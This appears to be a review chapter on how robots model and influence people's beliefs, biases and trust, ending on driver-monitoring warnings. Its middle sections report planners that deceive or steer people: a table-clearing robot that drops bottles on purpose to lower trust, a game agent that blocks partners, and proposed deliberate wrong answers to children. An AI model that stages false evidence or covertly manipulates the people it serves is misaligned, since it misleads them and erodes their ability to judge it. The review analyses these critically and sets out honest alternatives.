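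The robot itself may be wrong. *Knowing When to Yield* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a decision rule for a robot whose user contradicts it. The robot can accept the user's claim, reject it, ask a question or go and look, and it picks the option with the lowest expected cost. In one simulated task, the user says that a saltshaker is in a certain cabinet. The robot has no evidence either way, so accepting and rejecting each have an expected cost of 0.5. The cost is 0.25 for asking and 0.10 for looking, so the robot opens the cabinet. It finds only a bottle and a plate, and rejects the claim.

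A designer can use estimates of how harmful each kind of mistake is to decide how readily the robot should accept claims it cannot check. If wrongly rejecting a person's claim is three times as bad as wrongly accepting it, the robot should accept any claim it estimates is at least 25% likely to be true. If wrongly accepting is nine times as bad, as it might be with medicines, the claim must be at least 90% likely. Cheng and colleagues tested their rule only in a text simulation. Looking inside a simulated cabinet always gave a complete list of its contents, whereas a real robot can overlook a saltshaker behind a plate.

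A robot might also judge how likely a claim is to be true by estimating how reliable the speaker is. In *Would a robot trust you?* (Vinanzi, Patacchiola and colleagues, 2019), a robot asked people which of two places held a hidden sticker and learned which people gave correct answers. This makes sense for choosing between informants, but it could be harmful in a home. A person with a failing memory would find the robot giving less weight to their word every month, and might not know why.

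The stakes affect when a robot should speak as well as whom it should believe. *MindHelper* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a robot stay silent about a false belief until the belief blocks what the person is doing. In the paper's example, David is wrong about where the apple is, and the robot waits until he fails to find it before bringing it to him from the refrigerator. This spares people constant corrections, but in simulation even the best system tested made precise interventions only about 37% of the time.

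The rule suits mistakes that people soon discover, but not the baker's, because nothing stops the baker from pouring in the salt and no one will notice until someone tastes the cake. It is even less suitable for a patient who is about to take the wrong medication, an example from Hellou, Vinanzi and Cangelosi. In that case, a robot should speak before anything goes wrong, even at the risk of a false alarm.

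Pepper did what people asked after they dismissed its correction, which was reasonable for a game with coloured balls. Doing what the patient asks could be dangerous. The robot could decline to fetch the pills, say why and offer to call a pharmacist, while leaving the patient free to get up and take them. Refusing to help with a choice restricts a person less than preventing it, although the difference shrinks if the patient cannot reach the cupboard without the robot.

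### Whether robots need a theory of mind

Most of these researchers describe their robots as having or imitating a theory of mind. Elmadagli and Renoux (2026), in *Theory of Whose Mind?*, argue that robotics should abandon the concept. They object to its scientific basis and to what it implies about autistic people.

The usual test for theory of mind is a story about two girls. Sally puts a ball in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. A child who understands false beliefs should say that Sally will look in the basket. The hidden swap in Manchester puts the participant in Sally's position and the robot in the child's. In 1985 Simon Baron-Cohen and colleagues used the test to argue that autistic children lack a theory of mind, and others later called autistic people "mindblind". Some roboticists have compared robots without a theory of mind to autistic people, and Elmadagli and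 Renoux quote one who wrote of "curing robot Autism".

Elmadagli and Renoux consider this reasoning circular, because psychologists defined the ability by its supposed absence in autistic children and then used the definition to show that those children lacked it. They also cite evidence that the test does not measure what it should. Many autistic people pass it, and many non-autistic people fail. When autistic children get better at it, their parents and teachers do not rate their social adjustment any higher. The test also relies heavily on language. Deaf children of native signers develop typically on it, while deaf children in hearing families without native signers tend to be delayed.

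Elmadagli and Renoux also draw on the "double-empathy problem", an idea from the autistic scholar Damian Milton. Milton argues that autistic and non-autistic people have equal difficulty understanding each other, so the problem isn't confined to one group. Research supports this by showing that non-autistic people often misread autistic people's mental states. A robot built to read others the way a typical person does would make the same mistakes.

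This is a strong case against using a false-belief test to rank people's social abilities, but a weaker one against the idea that people attribute beliefs to one another at all. Elmadagli and Renoux write that nobody can mindread, because everyone's inferences depend on their own experience and biases. But a biased inference about what someone believes is still an inference, and in the double-empathy problem people make such inferences badly.

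The best defence of the robotics work is that a belief tracker does not need a general theory of minds. Pepper's network has six possible orders for three balls, and a record of what the participant has seen is enough to choose between them. The network does not depend on whether autistic people have a particular mental faculty, or on what counts as normal social behaviour. Elmadagli and Renoux largely accept this. They agree that robots need to handle false beliefs to collaborate with people, and say that this work can continue without the label "theory of mind". One of them has used the concept in earlier research.

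The reply works well when the robot only records who saw what, but less well when it has to interpret behaviour, because it needs assumptions about how people act on their beliefs, and these can be less accurate for some people than for others. A robot that checks where someone was looking to decide whether they noticed a swap could misjudge a blind person who heard it happen. *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) includes an experiment on a related error, in which a robot had the wrong model of its partner's attitude to risk. The team completed fewer tasks, and trust in the robot declined over time. Dropping the term "theory of mind" would not fix such a model. Designers would have to test it on the people it is likely to misread, who may include autistic people, and the Manchester, Barcelona and online experiments do not report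 whether any participants were autistic.

The reply also does not cover attempts to measure whether people think a robot has a theory of mind. Hellou and colleagues tried to measure this with three questions, about the robot's awareness, assistance and compliance. The answers were too inconsistent to combine into one score (their reliability was 0.59, and researchers usually want at least 0.7), so the team analysed each question separately. This fits Elmadagli and Renoux's complaint that the term "theory of mind" covers a loose collection of abilities.

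Another reason to prefer a plainer name does not depend on the dispute about autism. Visitors to the festival in Barcelona gave a faulty robot higher ratings because it seemed to know that someone had lied, and Rossi and colleagues call theory of mind "a powerful factor to manipulate their expectations and trust". A company that advertises a robot with a theory of mind could produce the same effect without improving the robot. If the company said instead that the robot keeps track of what people have seen, buyers would have a better idea of what they were getting.

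## A robot that predicts people from their biases

People sometimes know all the facts and still make a choice that looks like a mistake. A robot can't explain such a choice by checking the facts, as it could if the person had a false belief about what was in a jar. In *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020) gave robots a human model from behavioural economics so that they could predict such choices when people face risk.

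### One gamble, two predictions

Kwon and colleagues give the example of a choice between a guaranteed $100 and an 80% chance of $130. The gamble is worth $104 on average, but people tend to take the $100.

Robots that allow for human error usually rely on the noisily rational model, which is the assumption of approximate rationality that Dragan uses. It gives the probability of an action a as

P(a) = exp(θ × R(a)) / Σ exp(θ × R(a′))

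Here R(a) is the expected reward of action a, and the sum covers every available action. θ describes how reliably the person picks the best option. At θ = 0 they choose at random, and when θ is large they almost always choose the option with the highest expected reward. No value of θ makes the probability of choosing the gamble less than 50%, so this model cannot predict that most people will take the $100.

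Kwon and colleagues replaced the expected reward with a score from cumulative prospect theory, using formulas that Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, fitted to people's choices between gambles. One formula converts a reward R into the value a person feels:

v(R) = R^α for gains, and −λ(−R)^β for losses

The other converts a probability p into the weight a person gives it:

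w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

Losses use the exponent δ in place of γ. Tversky and Kahneman's median estimates were 0.88 for α and β, 2.25 for λ, 0.61 for γ and 0.69 for δ. With these numbers, each extra dollar counts for slightly less than the one before, and a loss weighs 2.25 times as much as an equal gain. People also exaggerate small probabilities and play down large ones, treating a 5% chance of a gain as about 13% and an 80% chance as about 61%.

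| Model (θ = 0.1) | Score of the certain $100 | Score of the gamble | Predicted share who gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisily rational | 100 | 0.8 × 130 = 104 | 60% |
| Prospect theory | 100^0.88 = 57.5 | 0.607 × 130^0.88 = 44.0 | 21% |

The exact percentages depend on θ, but with these estimates prospect theory puts the gamble below 50% at every θ above zero.

### Yellow lights and cup towers

In the first experiment, 30 people answered online questions that asked them to imagine they were returning a rental car and a traffic light ahead turned yellow. If they stopped, they would pay a fine for returning the car late. If they accelerated and the light turned red, they would get a $500 ticket. The researchers varied the chance of a red light (5% or 95%), how clearly they described it, and whether people had eight seconds to decide or no time limit.

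In every version, most people stopped. At 95%, stopping had the better average outcome, and the two models predicted people's choices about equally well. At 5%, accelerating had the better average outcome, and the prospect-theory model fitted people's choices much better.

The other task was building a tower from five cups with a robot arm. A stable tower always earned 20 points. An unstable one earned 105 points if it stood, but it collapsed 80% of the time, for an average of 21. Most of the 50 people surveyed online preferred the stable tower. Ten people then worked with the real arm and built the stable tower in 75% of trials. The noisily rational robot predicted that they would build the unstable tower, so it often reached for the cup the person wanted. With the prospect-theory robot, people finished sooner and felt they had worked more efficiently, and the arm travelled a shorter distance.

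The experiment shows that a robot collaborates better when it predicts people correctly, but it is weaker evidence for prospect theory. In the two surveys, the researchers scored each model on the same answers they had used to fit it. The prospect-theory model had six adjustable parameters. Its rival had one, and could never predict that fewer than half of people would choose the better option. Any model that could predict that most people play safe would have beaten it. With Tversky and Kahneman's median estimates, prospect theory gives the unstable tower a higher value than the stable one (15.7 against 14.0), so the robot needed different parameter values to predict people's choices in this task. A robot that counted which tower people chose might have done just as well.

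A maze game with 17 players was a fairer test because the researchers fitted the models on one maze and tested them on another. Prospect theory still predicted better. It also explained some reckless choices, such as 12 players giving up a guaranteed 2 points for a 5% chance of 25.

Later results are less favourable to prospect theory. In *Prospect Theory in Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2025), ten people moved a robot's handle to a target in half a second. The robot either helped them or shoved the handle sideways, and a screen showed the chance of a shove, from 10% to 90%. Five people generally braced for a shove whatever the odds, and the other five braced more often as the odds rose. Prospect theory fitted their choices about as well as a plain logistic curve, which has no psychological assumptions built in. The prospect theory estimates of how people weighed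 probabilities also changed when the researchers started the fitting from different values.

Other researchers have replaced such formulas with language models. Binz and colleagues built one called Centaur by training an existing model on over 10 million choices that about 60,000 people made in 160 psychology experiments. Pirolli and colleagues report in *Not Even Wrong* (2025) that Centaur outperformed every specialised model it was compared with, but they dispute that predicting behaviour explains it. Smaller models now predict almost as well. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) includes a test on a loss-aversion experiment that was not in the training data. A model with 4 billion parameters typically gave the choice a person made a probability of about 59%. Centaur, with 70 billion, gave it 60%, and guessing would give 50%. Predicting how people respond to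 possible losses now takes less computing power, but it is still not very accurate for a single choice.

### Why behaviour does not reveal mistakes

Even a robot that predicted a person's every choice perfectly could not identify which ones were mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved this by modelling behaviour as the result of a hidden reward function R, which describes what the person wants, and a hidden planner p, which turns those wants into actions and contains all the person's reasoning and biases. A pair of p and R fits if p(R) equals the observed behaviour.

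The proof takes one step. Pick any goal at all, then define a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the goal is. That pair fits, so every goal is compatible with every pattern of behaviour. Someone who builds the stable tower could match any of these descriptions:

| What the person wants | How they choose |
|---|---|
| As many points as possible | With an exaggerated preference for certainty |
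| Nothing | By a fixed routine that happens to produce these actions |
| To do exactly what they are doing | Perfectly rationally |
| To avoid doing what they are doing | By always picking the worst option |

When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. The last three rows need only a few lines of code beyond a description of the behaviour itself, so they are about as simple as any explanation can be. Reversing both the goal and the planner also takes very little code, so we cannot even use simplicity to distinguish a person who wants points from one who hates points and is hopeless at avoiding them. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation in the first row is more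 complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify how strongly each bias affects each choice.

A person who chooses a certain $100 over an 80% chance of $130 may have no bias. They might value money by its square root, so that $100 is worth 10 to them, $130 is worth 11.4, and the gamble is worth only 0.8 × 11.4, or 9.1. More observations can distinguish this person from one who follows prospect theory. Suppose both are offered a choice between a 25% chance of $100 and a 20% chance of $130, which divides each original probability by four. The square-root chooser still prefers the chance of $100 (2.5 to 2.3), while someone who fits Tversky and Kahneman's estimates now prefers the chance of $130 (18.9 to 16.7).

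An observer who saw someone switch in this way would still have to decide whether the switch was an error. The person may want to avoid the regret of gambling away a sure $100, which would make the switch reasonable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study in which Slovic and Tversky asked people about the Allais paradox, a well-known puzzle of this type. People disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side.

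A wrong assumption about bias can also mislead a robot about what people want. In *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026) simulated users who compared a robot's possible movements through a crowd. Some of these users exaggerated rare dangers, as prospect theory predicts. A learning program that assumed they weighed probabilities accurately distorted its estimate of their goals to fit their caution, and then chose worse movements for them. But a program that assumed the prospect-theory bias did worse with users who had no bias.

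### Who decides what counts as a bias

Kwon and colleagues call it suboptimal to stop at a yellow light that has a 5% chance of turning red. This is true if only money matters. A driver who stops to avoid the risk of running a red light has a different aim and makes no error in pursuing it. In the cup task, the supposed mistake loses one point out of 21 on average, which many people would happily give up for certainty.

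Calling a choice biased is partly a judgement about what the person ought to want. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the problem to David Hume's argument that a description of how things are cannot establish how they ought to be without a further assumption. The experiment by Lin and colleagues shows how easily a preference can be mistaken for a bias. One participant explained, "I only care about succeeding; the extra effort is not a concern." The researchers cite such explanations as evidence of "stable internal biases", but this participant was describing a goal.

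To keep out of the person's way, the cup-stacking robot only had to predict which cup they would take, so it did not need to settle any of this. A robot that tried to persuade people to build the unstable tower would need to establish that they were wrong to avoid it.

One reply is to give the robot extra assumptions. People constantly judge each other's choices irrational and often agree, so they must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and hope that a small set would be enough. A designer might assume, for instance, that people's choices show what they want when one option is clearly better. Kwon and colleagues found that people chose the option with the higher expected reward 93% of the time in such cases. This is a reasonable starting point, but judgements about rationality vary between cultures and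 individuals, so someone still has to choose whose assumptions the robot uses.

The other obvious reply is that the robot could ask the person. Armstrong and Mindermann object that people's accounts of their own values change with details as minor as the order of the questions, and that people often overlook their own biases. An answer is also just more behaviour, so the robot can learn from it only by assuming that people mostly mean what they say. But that assumption is much weaker than a full theory of human error, and people can correct their answers if they change their minds. Asking also takes little effort. A robot could tell someone that the unstable tower earns slightly more on average and ask whether they want to try it. If they say no, the robot has no good reason to press them.

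### Changing what a person learns

A robot that pursues its best guess at a person's goals has a reason to influence that person as well as predict what they will do. Armstrong and Mindermann show that if the person pursues those goals badly, the robot can score higher by taking control of their behaviour. It may also score higher by giving them new goals that are easier to satisfy.

In *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023) built a robot that influences people for a more modest purpose, to teach them to steer it. Participants guided a robot arm to four points on a table by moving a finger in front of a webcam. The arm had a fault that pulled it to one side, and participants had to learn to compensate.

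The researchers first recorded 12 people learning to use the arm without help. They trained a neural network to estimate how each person's understanding of the arm changed with every movement they saw, assuming that people's commands made sense given what they understood at the time. A planner then treated this understanding as a hidden state that the robot could change, much as Chen and colleagues' planner treats trust. The planner lost reward when the person misunderstood the arm or when the robot departed from the person's commands. The arm's movement was an equal blend of the person's command and the robot's.

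The planner exaggerated the fault at the start so that people would notice it sooner. Ten new participants each used the arm with and without this teaching, and their commands were significantly closer to ideal with it. The researchers measured the commands, not the blended movement, so the improvement was the participants' own. The participants were trying to reach the four points and got better at it, so they were better off by their own standard. But they did not feel that they had improved or that they understood the arm better, perhaps because each session was so short.

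The arm briefly gave people a false impression of its fault to leave them with a more accurate one. Someone who does not notice this teaching cannot object to the method. The researchers could easily tell people beforehand, but the human model is based on the assumption that people attribute the arm's movements to their own commands. A warning could make that assumption false, so the researchers would have to test whether the teaching still worked.

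The same method changed the goals of simulated people. In one simulation, a person steers an object towards one of three trays without noticing that only one has room. The robot knows which tray is free and pushes towards it early on until the person adopts it as their goal. The robot is rewarded for finishing the task with little intervention, not for changing the person's mind, but an early push saves effort later.

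A person who just wants to put the object down is better off, and Tian and colleagues note that this person's underlying aim may stay the same while only the intermediate goal changes. But their model uses one variable for a person's understanding of the arm, preferred way of moving it and goal, so the robot replaces a preference in the same way that it corrects a misunderstanding. The simulations assume that the robot knows best, but it would influence the person just as strongly if it were wrong about the trays. Tian and colleagues also warn that the network could misread a bias such as short-sightedness and influence people in unintended ways.

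### Learning to steer people from recordings

Tian and colleagues specified what the robot should teach, but in *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023) let a program find its own ways to influence people. It learned from recordings of pairs of people playing a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two players cook and deliver soup. Offline reinforcement learning uses a fixed set of recordings to estimate which actions lead to reward, so the program can learn without experimenting on people.

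The program could learn the tactic without a recording of it succeeding. In some recordings, a player picked up a plate by mistake and put it down on a counter, and in others, a player picked up a plate because it was nearby. The program combined these events and learned to leave a plate next to its partner to get them to serve the soup. In one game, the partner dropped an onion so they could serve it.

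A second version also estimated the partner's current strategy. When soups made only from tomatoes earned double, this version blocked partners who were heading for the onions and went back to its own work once they turned to the tomatoes. In tests with ten people, both versions scored higher than programs that imitated the recorded players. The second version had no such advantage with a scripted partner that always chose onions, which suggests that its extra points with people came from changing what they did.

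Leaving out a plate is a nudge because the partner can ignore it, whereas blocking the onions removes an option, at least for a while. The program gives no preference to the gentler tactic unless its reward includes one.

It is also unclear whether the partners benefited by their own standard. Hong and colleagues measured success by a score that included the bonus, and they do not say whether the ten partners knew about it. Partners who knew and wanted a high score benefited from the help. For partners who thought all soups were worth the same, choosing onions was not a mistake, and the program only hindered them. Hong and colleagues call this kind of influence a "double-edged sword", because a program with a wrong model of what people value can make them worse off. They recommend giving the program a proper measure of its own uncertainty. In this game, the program could also have told its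 partner that tomatoes were worth double.

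## A robot that fails on purpose to lower trust

Hong and colleagues' program learned to change what its partners did. Chen and colleagues built a table-clearing planner that can raise or lower people's trust in a robot. In one simulation, it lowers trust by having the robot drop things on purpose.

### How the planner represents trust

The table holds three sealed water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. The robot reaches for one object at a time, and the person either lets it carry on or steps in and moves the object themselves. Both share the same rewards:

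| Outcome | Bottle | Can | Glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| The robot drops it | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| The person steps in | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Trust is a number from 1 to 7 that the robot cannot see. To learn how it changes, Chen and colleagues used data from 222 people who watched online videos of a robot clearing the table. For each object, they decided whether to step in and then answered four questions, such as how far they could count on the robot to do its job. Their average answer was their trust at that moment. The researchers then fitted a straight line for each kind of event, such as the robot moving a bottle or dropping the can:

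new trust = α × old trust + β + random variation

The robot's successes raised trust, and its failures lowered it, most steeply when trust was high. When the person stepped in, trust stayed the same or fell slightly.

Trust then affects behaviour in two steps. It first sets b, the person's belief that the robot will succeed with a particular object, on a scale from 0 to 1. The person then weighs the rewards by that belief. For the glass, the average reward they expect from letting the robot proceed is 3b − 9(1 − b). The sigmoid function, S(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), turns this number into the probability that they let it proceed. At b = 0.9 the expected reward is 1.8 and the probability is 0.86. At b = 0.7 the expected reward is −0.6 and the probability is 0.35. The same calculation for the other objects gives these chances that the person lets the robot carry on:

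| Belief in success | Bottle | Can | Glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 71% | 80% | 86% |
| 0.7 | 67% | 55% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 27% | 5% |

Losing trust in the robot hardly changes how people respond when it reaches for a bottle, but makes them much more likely to intervene when it reaches for the glass. The robot therefore learns much more about a person's trust by reaching for something breakable than by reaching for a bottle.

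The data support this model only modestly. A version without trust, in which people's belief in success never changed, fitted their choices almost as well (a log-likelihood of −156.4, against −153.4 for the version with trust, where higher is better). The version with trust had two adjustable numbers per object instead of one, so it should have fitted somewhat better in any case.

### Bottles first

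Chen and colleagues tested the planner on 201 people online and 20 who worked with a real robot arm. About half worked with a robot that used the planner, which moved the bottles first and the glass last. The others worked with a robot that ignored trust and started with the glass, which had the highest reward.

Online, people stepped in 54% less often for the can and 31% less often for the glass when the robot used the planner. In person, nobody stepped in for the can, and interventions on the glass fell by 71%. Teams with the planner scored significantly higher in both experiments, but their average trust was not significantly higher. Chen and colleagues attribute this partly to early successes having a larger effect on trust, so that people who let the robot without the planner take the glass at the start gained a lot of trust at once.

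The robot never failed in these experiments, so each success was accurate evidence of its ability, and raising people's trust made their beliefs about it more accurate. Raising trust may not have required a model of anyone's mind. A fixed rule to start with the objects that matter least would have produced much the same order, and the experiments did not test a robot that followed such a rule.

### Dropping the bottles to save the glass

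The researchers then assumed that the robot would drop the glass 90% of the time. Letting it try scores an average of 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9 = −7.8 points, while stepping in scores 0, so the team does best if the person does not trust the robot with the glass.

At first the planner could choose only the order of the objects, and it sent the robot to the glass first, when people were most likely to step in. Chen and colleagues then let the planner also make the robot fail deliberately with any object, and cut the reward for moving a bottle from 1 point to 0.3. In the resulting plan, the robot reaches for the can first to test the person's trust. If the person steps in, their trust is already low, and the robot goes on to the glass without failing on purpose. If they let it take the can, the robot infers that their trust is high. It then deliberately drops the bottles and leaves the glass until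 last, when the person is likely to step in.

The lower reward makes deliberate failure worthwhile more often. Dropping three bottles loses at most 0.9 points, so it is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of the robot attempting the glass by about 12 percentage points (0.9 ÷ 7.8). At the original reward, the same drops could lose 3 points and would need to reduce that chance by about 38 percentage points.

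Chen and colleagues computed this plan but tested it only on simulated people. Over 10,000 simulated runs it scored −1.36 on average, against −1.65 for a plan that maximised trust, so maximising trust can be a mistake when a robot is unreliable. We can't tell how much the staged failures helped, because Chen and colleagues do not report the score of a robot that maximised reward without them. The plan also still failed often. If nothing else on the table lost points, its average score means that the simulated people let the robot attempt the glass in at least 17% of runs.

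### Protection by false evidence

The plan does protect people. Someone who trusts this robot with a wine glass is mistaken, and broken glass is dangerous, while a sealed bottle survives a fall. The arm has no speech, so it cannot tell them this. The robot also does not gain at the person's expense, as it would if it gave false advice, expecting them to reject it because they distrusted the robot.

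A similar argument applies to robots that work with children, who may trust them too much and may not understand a warning. Geiskkovitch and Young (2023), in *Trust Calibration Through Intentional Errors*, suggest that such robots could deliberately give wrong answers or respond slowly. They offer this as a research agenda, not a tested method. A wrong answer also does more harm than a dropped bottle if the child is using the robot to learn.

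The planner that Chen and colleagues say calibrates trust does so only for the glass. In an invented example, a person thinks the robot has a 90% chance of succeeding with any object, when its real chances are 10% for the glass and 100% for a bottle. After three deliberate drops, the person puts both chances at 40%. Their error about the glass has shrunk from 80 percentage points to 30, but their error about bottles has grown from 10 to 60. They are no better informed overall, although their remaining mistakes are less serious. The planner does not account for the larger error about bottles because it represents trust in the whole robot with one number. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a model with several dimensions might be more accurate.

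The staged drop is deception even on most narrow definitions. The robot creates a false belief about its ability to handle the bottles, and the planner selects the action for its effect on the person's trust. The plan works only if people take the drop for a real failure. Chen and colleagues assume that people do not suspect the robot of deliberate deception, but this plan gives them a reason to suspect it. Once they do, they can learn less from a dropped bottle about what the robot can do, and they might take a real failure for a staged one.

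People who discover that a robot failed on purpose could also change their view of its motives. In *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025), 44 students followed a virtual partner, either a soldier or a four-legged robot, through a military scouting game. After an explosion, the partner said either that its sensor had been too weak to detect the explosive or that it had chosen the quickest route despite the risk. Students rated how far the partner acted in their interest on a scale from 1 to 5. This rating recovered from 3.1 to 3.8 when the partner described an error, but fell from 3.2 to 2.7 when it described a choice. The results were similar for the soldier and the robot. A staged failure is a choice that looks like an error, so people who found out might react as the students did to the partner's choice. They might also be more forgiving, because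 the partner in the game had endangered the students to save time, while the table-clearing robot was trying to prevent an accident.

It is also hard to predict how long the effect on trust would last. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) estimates that a successful delivery turns low trust into high trust only 21% of the time, so recovery would take about five successes on average. The table-clearing task ends after five objects, and the planner does not account for a person who then refuses the robot's help with bottles for weeks. But *Do Mistakes Matter?* (2024) describes a bathing robot that made deliberate errors as part of an experiment. Trust fell when the errors began, then returned almost to its starting level even though the errors continued. If people react like that, keeping trust low would require the robot to fail again and again.

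The kind of failure matters too. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026) had 54 people solve puzzles with a robot arm that was scripted to fail three times. Each time, it froze, put a piece in the wrong place or closed its gripper too loosely. Three failures of the same kind reduced trust less than three different ones. Chen and colleagues' planner cannot allow for this, because it predicts trust only from the current level of trust and the latest event. It could therefore overestimate how much trust falls when a robot drops three bottles in a row.

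The simplest objection is that deception looked useful because the planner had no option to leave the glass alone. The robot had to reach for every object until the table was clear. If it could have left the glass for the person, its score would never have fallen below zero, provided it handled the can reliably. Under the researchers' rewards, that would have been better than any plan that averaged −1.36.

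### Honest ways to lower trust

A robot without speech can still show what it cannot do. In *Getting to Know One Another*, Lee, Fong and colleagues (2020), one of whom had also worked on the table-clearing planner, built a planner that also allows deliberate "failure actions", but their robot expressed them by hovering over an item it could not pick up. The new planner tracks what the person believes about the robot's ability with each type of item, and earns extra reward when those beliefs match the truth. The reward measures the overlap between the person's estimates and the true probabilities by adding the smaller of the two success probabilities to the smaller of the two failure probabilities.

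In the invented example above, the staged drops would raise the overlap for the glass from 0.2 to 0.7 and lower it for a bottle from 0.9 to 0.4. The two changes cancel out, so staging the drops would not increase this reward. Hovering over the glass could raise the overlap for the glass without lowering it for the bottle.

Lee and colleagues had 28 people collect items on a shopping list with a real robot, and analysed the results for 24. The robot could not pick up small sweets, and people gradually formed more accurate beliefs about its abilities. They scored higher in the last three rounds and reported more trust at the end than people whose robot had a standard planner. The standard planner had no model of anyone's abilities, so the experiment can't show how much of the benefit came from hovering.

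Designers can also set requirements for trust directly. Yu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications*, give the example of a self-driving car that must keep its driver's trust from falling below 2 out of 7. When it arrives, the car must also estimate at least a 50% chance that the driver's trust is 6 or higher. A written requirement is easier for others to inspect than the side effects of a reward. But this one requires high trust regardless of how well the car drives, so it could encourage overtrust.

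Movement is an imprecise way to communicate. *Anatomy of Uncertainty* (2026) points out that a robot may be physically able to do a task but unsure which object it is looking at. Someone who saw an arm hesitate over a wine glass might try to help by pointing to the glass when they should pick it up instead.

Words can convey a robot's ability more exactly than a deliberate failure can. In *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026) showed people how real robots had performed household tasks, using phrases such as "1/5 times, or 20% of the time". They recruited 112 people online and 14 for a version with a real robot. People without robotics training interpreted success rates much as experts would, and they also valued descriptions of how the robot was likely to fail. They wanted both the robot's record on similar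 tasks and its own estimate for the new one. The estimates in the online experiment were actually real test results, so it did not show what happens when a robot misjudges its own ability.

A general disclaimer may do little to lower trust. UC Merced's *Study: People Facing Life-or-Death Choice Put Too Much Trust in AI* (2024) describes an experiment in which about two-thirds of people let a robot change their minds in simulated life-or-death decisions. The robot's advice was random, and the researchers had told participants that it could be wrong.

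A warning seems to work better when it comes at the moment of decision. Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, analysed data from 116 people who flew a simulated drone to look for potholes. At each stop they could inspect the road themselves or leave it to the drone, whose accuracy fell from 90% to 50% when a storm began. The screen showed the drone's reliability throughout. The program flagged overtrust when a person chose the drone at least twice in three stops, including the latest, although they would probably have done better themselves. It then warned some people.

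| Warning | Share of inspections people did themselves in the storm |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Warning sign | 37% |
| Drone with cartoon eyes | 37% |
| Falling tone | 42% |
| "This choice might not be a good idea" | 63% |

Only the written message led to a significantly higher share than no warning. People who saw the indicator alone inspected slightly more of the road themselves after the storm began, but the change was not significant. The written message also made people better at telling damaged road from sound road, although their overall accuracy (72%, compared with 60% without warnings) was not significantly higher.

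This method needs only a record of people's choices and an estimate of who would do the task better. It resembles the alerts given to drivers who stop watching the road. But it can misclassify a preference as overtrust. The drone was faster, and some people may have knowingly accepted more errors to save time. The message lets them make that choice, whereas a robot that failed on purpose would be using false information to change their minds.

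A machine can give an honest warning only if it can estimate its own reliability well. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* (Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues, 2025) compared two image-labelling programs that were both right 80% of the time and asked for help when their confidence was low. One based its confidence on the probability it gave to its chosen label. The other used a second network trained to predict whether the label was correct. In the first round, people let through about 2.4 errors per 50 images with the second program, compared with 4.8 with the first, and took over unnecessarily 4.1 times rather than 9.4. The study had only 16 participants, all engineers and scientists from the company that ran it, and did not involve a robot.

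An AI that expresses doubt about correct work can lead people to reject it. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), researchers added expressions of doubt to exactly the turns where an AI was wrong. People's acceptance of the errors fell from 59% to 34%, with little effect on correct turns. When the researchers used the AI's own measure of uncertainty to place the doubts, 69% fell on real errors. Acceptance of those errors fell from 57% to 41%, but acceptance of correct turns that were wrongly doubted fell from 87% to 49%. The differences in this second version were not statistically significant, but they suggest that badly placed doubts could do more harm than good.

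Staged failures need the same self-knowledge, so this is not an argument for them. Chen and colleagues' planner had the robot drop the bottles only because the researchers had specified how often it would drop the glass.

Admitting uncertainty can also raise trust when the aim is to lower it. *Uncertainty on Display* (2025) tested a self-driving car that showed pedestrians how confident it was. In interviews, 12 people said they would trust a car more if it communicated its uncertainty, and one took this as a sign of honesty. Eight said they would trust it less. A robot that admits it is bad at handling glasses might therefore seem more trustworthy in general, which does no harm as long as people still pick up the glass themselves.

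The robot can make a person more likely to take over a task by asking them to. *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation* (2025) describes a robot that divides a task with a person and estimates how likely they are to help. In one session, the person refused two requests, and the estimate dropped to 5%. The robot then explained that it could not use scissors. The person accepted the next two requests, and the estimate rose to 80%. The explanation gave the person a true reason to take over, though one session cannot establish that it was why they agreed. The estimate also stops the robot from pestering someone who is unwilling to help. In a household with several people, however, the same calculation could lead the robot to give most of the work to whoever finds it hardest to refuse.

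## Cars that watch for drivers who rely on them too much

Okamura and Yamada's program warned people who left too many inspections to a drone. Many cars with partial automation now give similar warnings to drivers who stop watching the road. Partial automation, also called Level 2, steers and controls speed, but the driver must watch for hazards and take over when it fails. Tesla's Autopilot and Ford's BlueCruise are examples.

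### What the car senses

A car can monitor its driver with a sensor that registers small turns of the steering wheel, or with a camera that estimates where the driver's head and eyes are pointing. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, studied the 2020 Tesla Model 3, whose Autopilot then used only the steering sensor. A driver who did not move the wheel enough got a series of warnings:

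| Stage | Warning | What the car did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Grey icon of hands on a wheel, text instruction, flashing blue light | Kept driving |
| 2 | Red icon, faster flashing, one tone | Kept driving |
| 3 | Red icon, faster flashing, two tones | Kept driving |
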